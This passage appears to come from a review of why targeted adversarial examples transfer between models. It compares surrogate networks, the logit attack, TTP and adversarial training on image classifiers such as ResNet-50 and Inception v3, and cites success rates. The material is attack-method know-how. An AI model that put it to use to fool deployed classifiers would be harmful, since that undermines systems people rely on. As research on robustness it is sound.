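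Olivier and colleagues suggest feature overlap as the explanation. Many different sets of features are sufficient for transcription, so two recognisers trained only to transcribe may rely on different ones. Predicting the recording itself requires nearly all of the features, so models pretrained to do this should share more of them. However, they did not measure the overlap, and the pretrained models also have similar architectures, which might explain the result instead.

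Image classifiers provide similar evidence. Zeng and colleagues replaced their ResNet-50 surrogate with one given mild adversarial training, which is thought to make a network rely on more robust features. Without fine-tuning, the logit attack's success rate rose from 9.1% to 26.1% on Inception v3 and from 70.0% to 78.6% on DenseNet-121, but fell from 61.9% to 55.9% on VGG-16. On Inception v3, changing the surrogate raised the success rate more than using AaF with the ordinary surrogate did.

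If attackers lacked information about the target class, training on images of that class should help. TTP, a method from 2021, does this by training a separate image generator for each target. Zhao and colleagues compared it with the logit attack, which uses no such images. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and DenseNet-121 as the victim, TTP had a success rate of 79.6% and the logit attack 75.9%. With four ResNets as surrogates, the logit attack reached 99.4% and TTP 92.9%, so ordinary classifiers already contain most of the information an attack on this victim needs. TTP had a larger advantage against Inception v3, a harder victim. In Zeng and colleagues' test, it reached 39.8%, while the best of their fine-tuned attacks reached 24.4%.

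Targeted and untargeted transfer may also depend on different properties of the networks. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports a correlation of only 0.39 between the two success rates. It also reports lower rates for untargeted attacks than for targeted ones, the reverse of the usual result, so it probably defines success differently and the figure is hard to compare with the others.

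A better optimiser can only find features that the surrogate has. ResNet-50 evidently had many, since the logit loss and 280 more steps raised success on DenseNet-121 from 27% to 72% with the same perturbation budget. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, the same changes raised it from 0.8% to only 5.3%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the skip connections in ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, which pass a layer's output directly to later layers, make these networks better surrogates.
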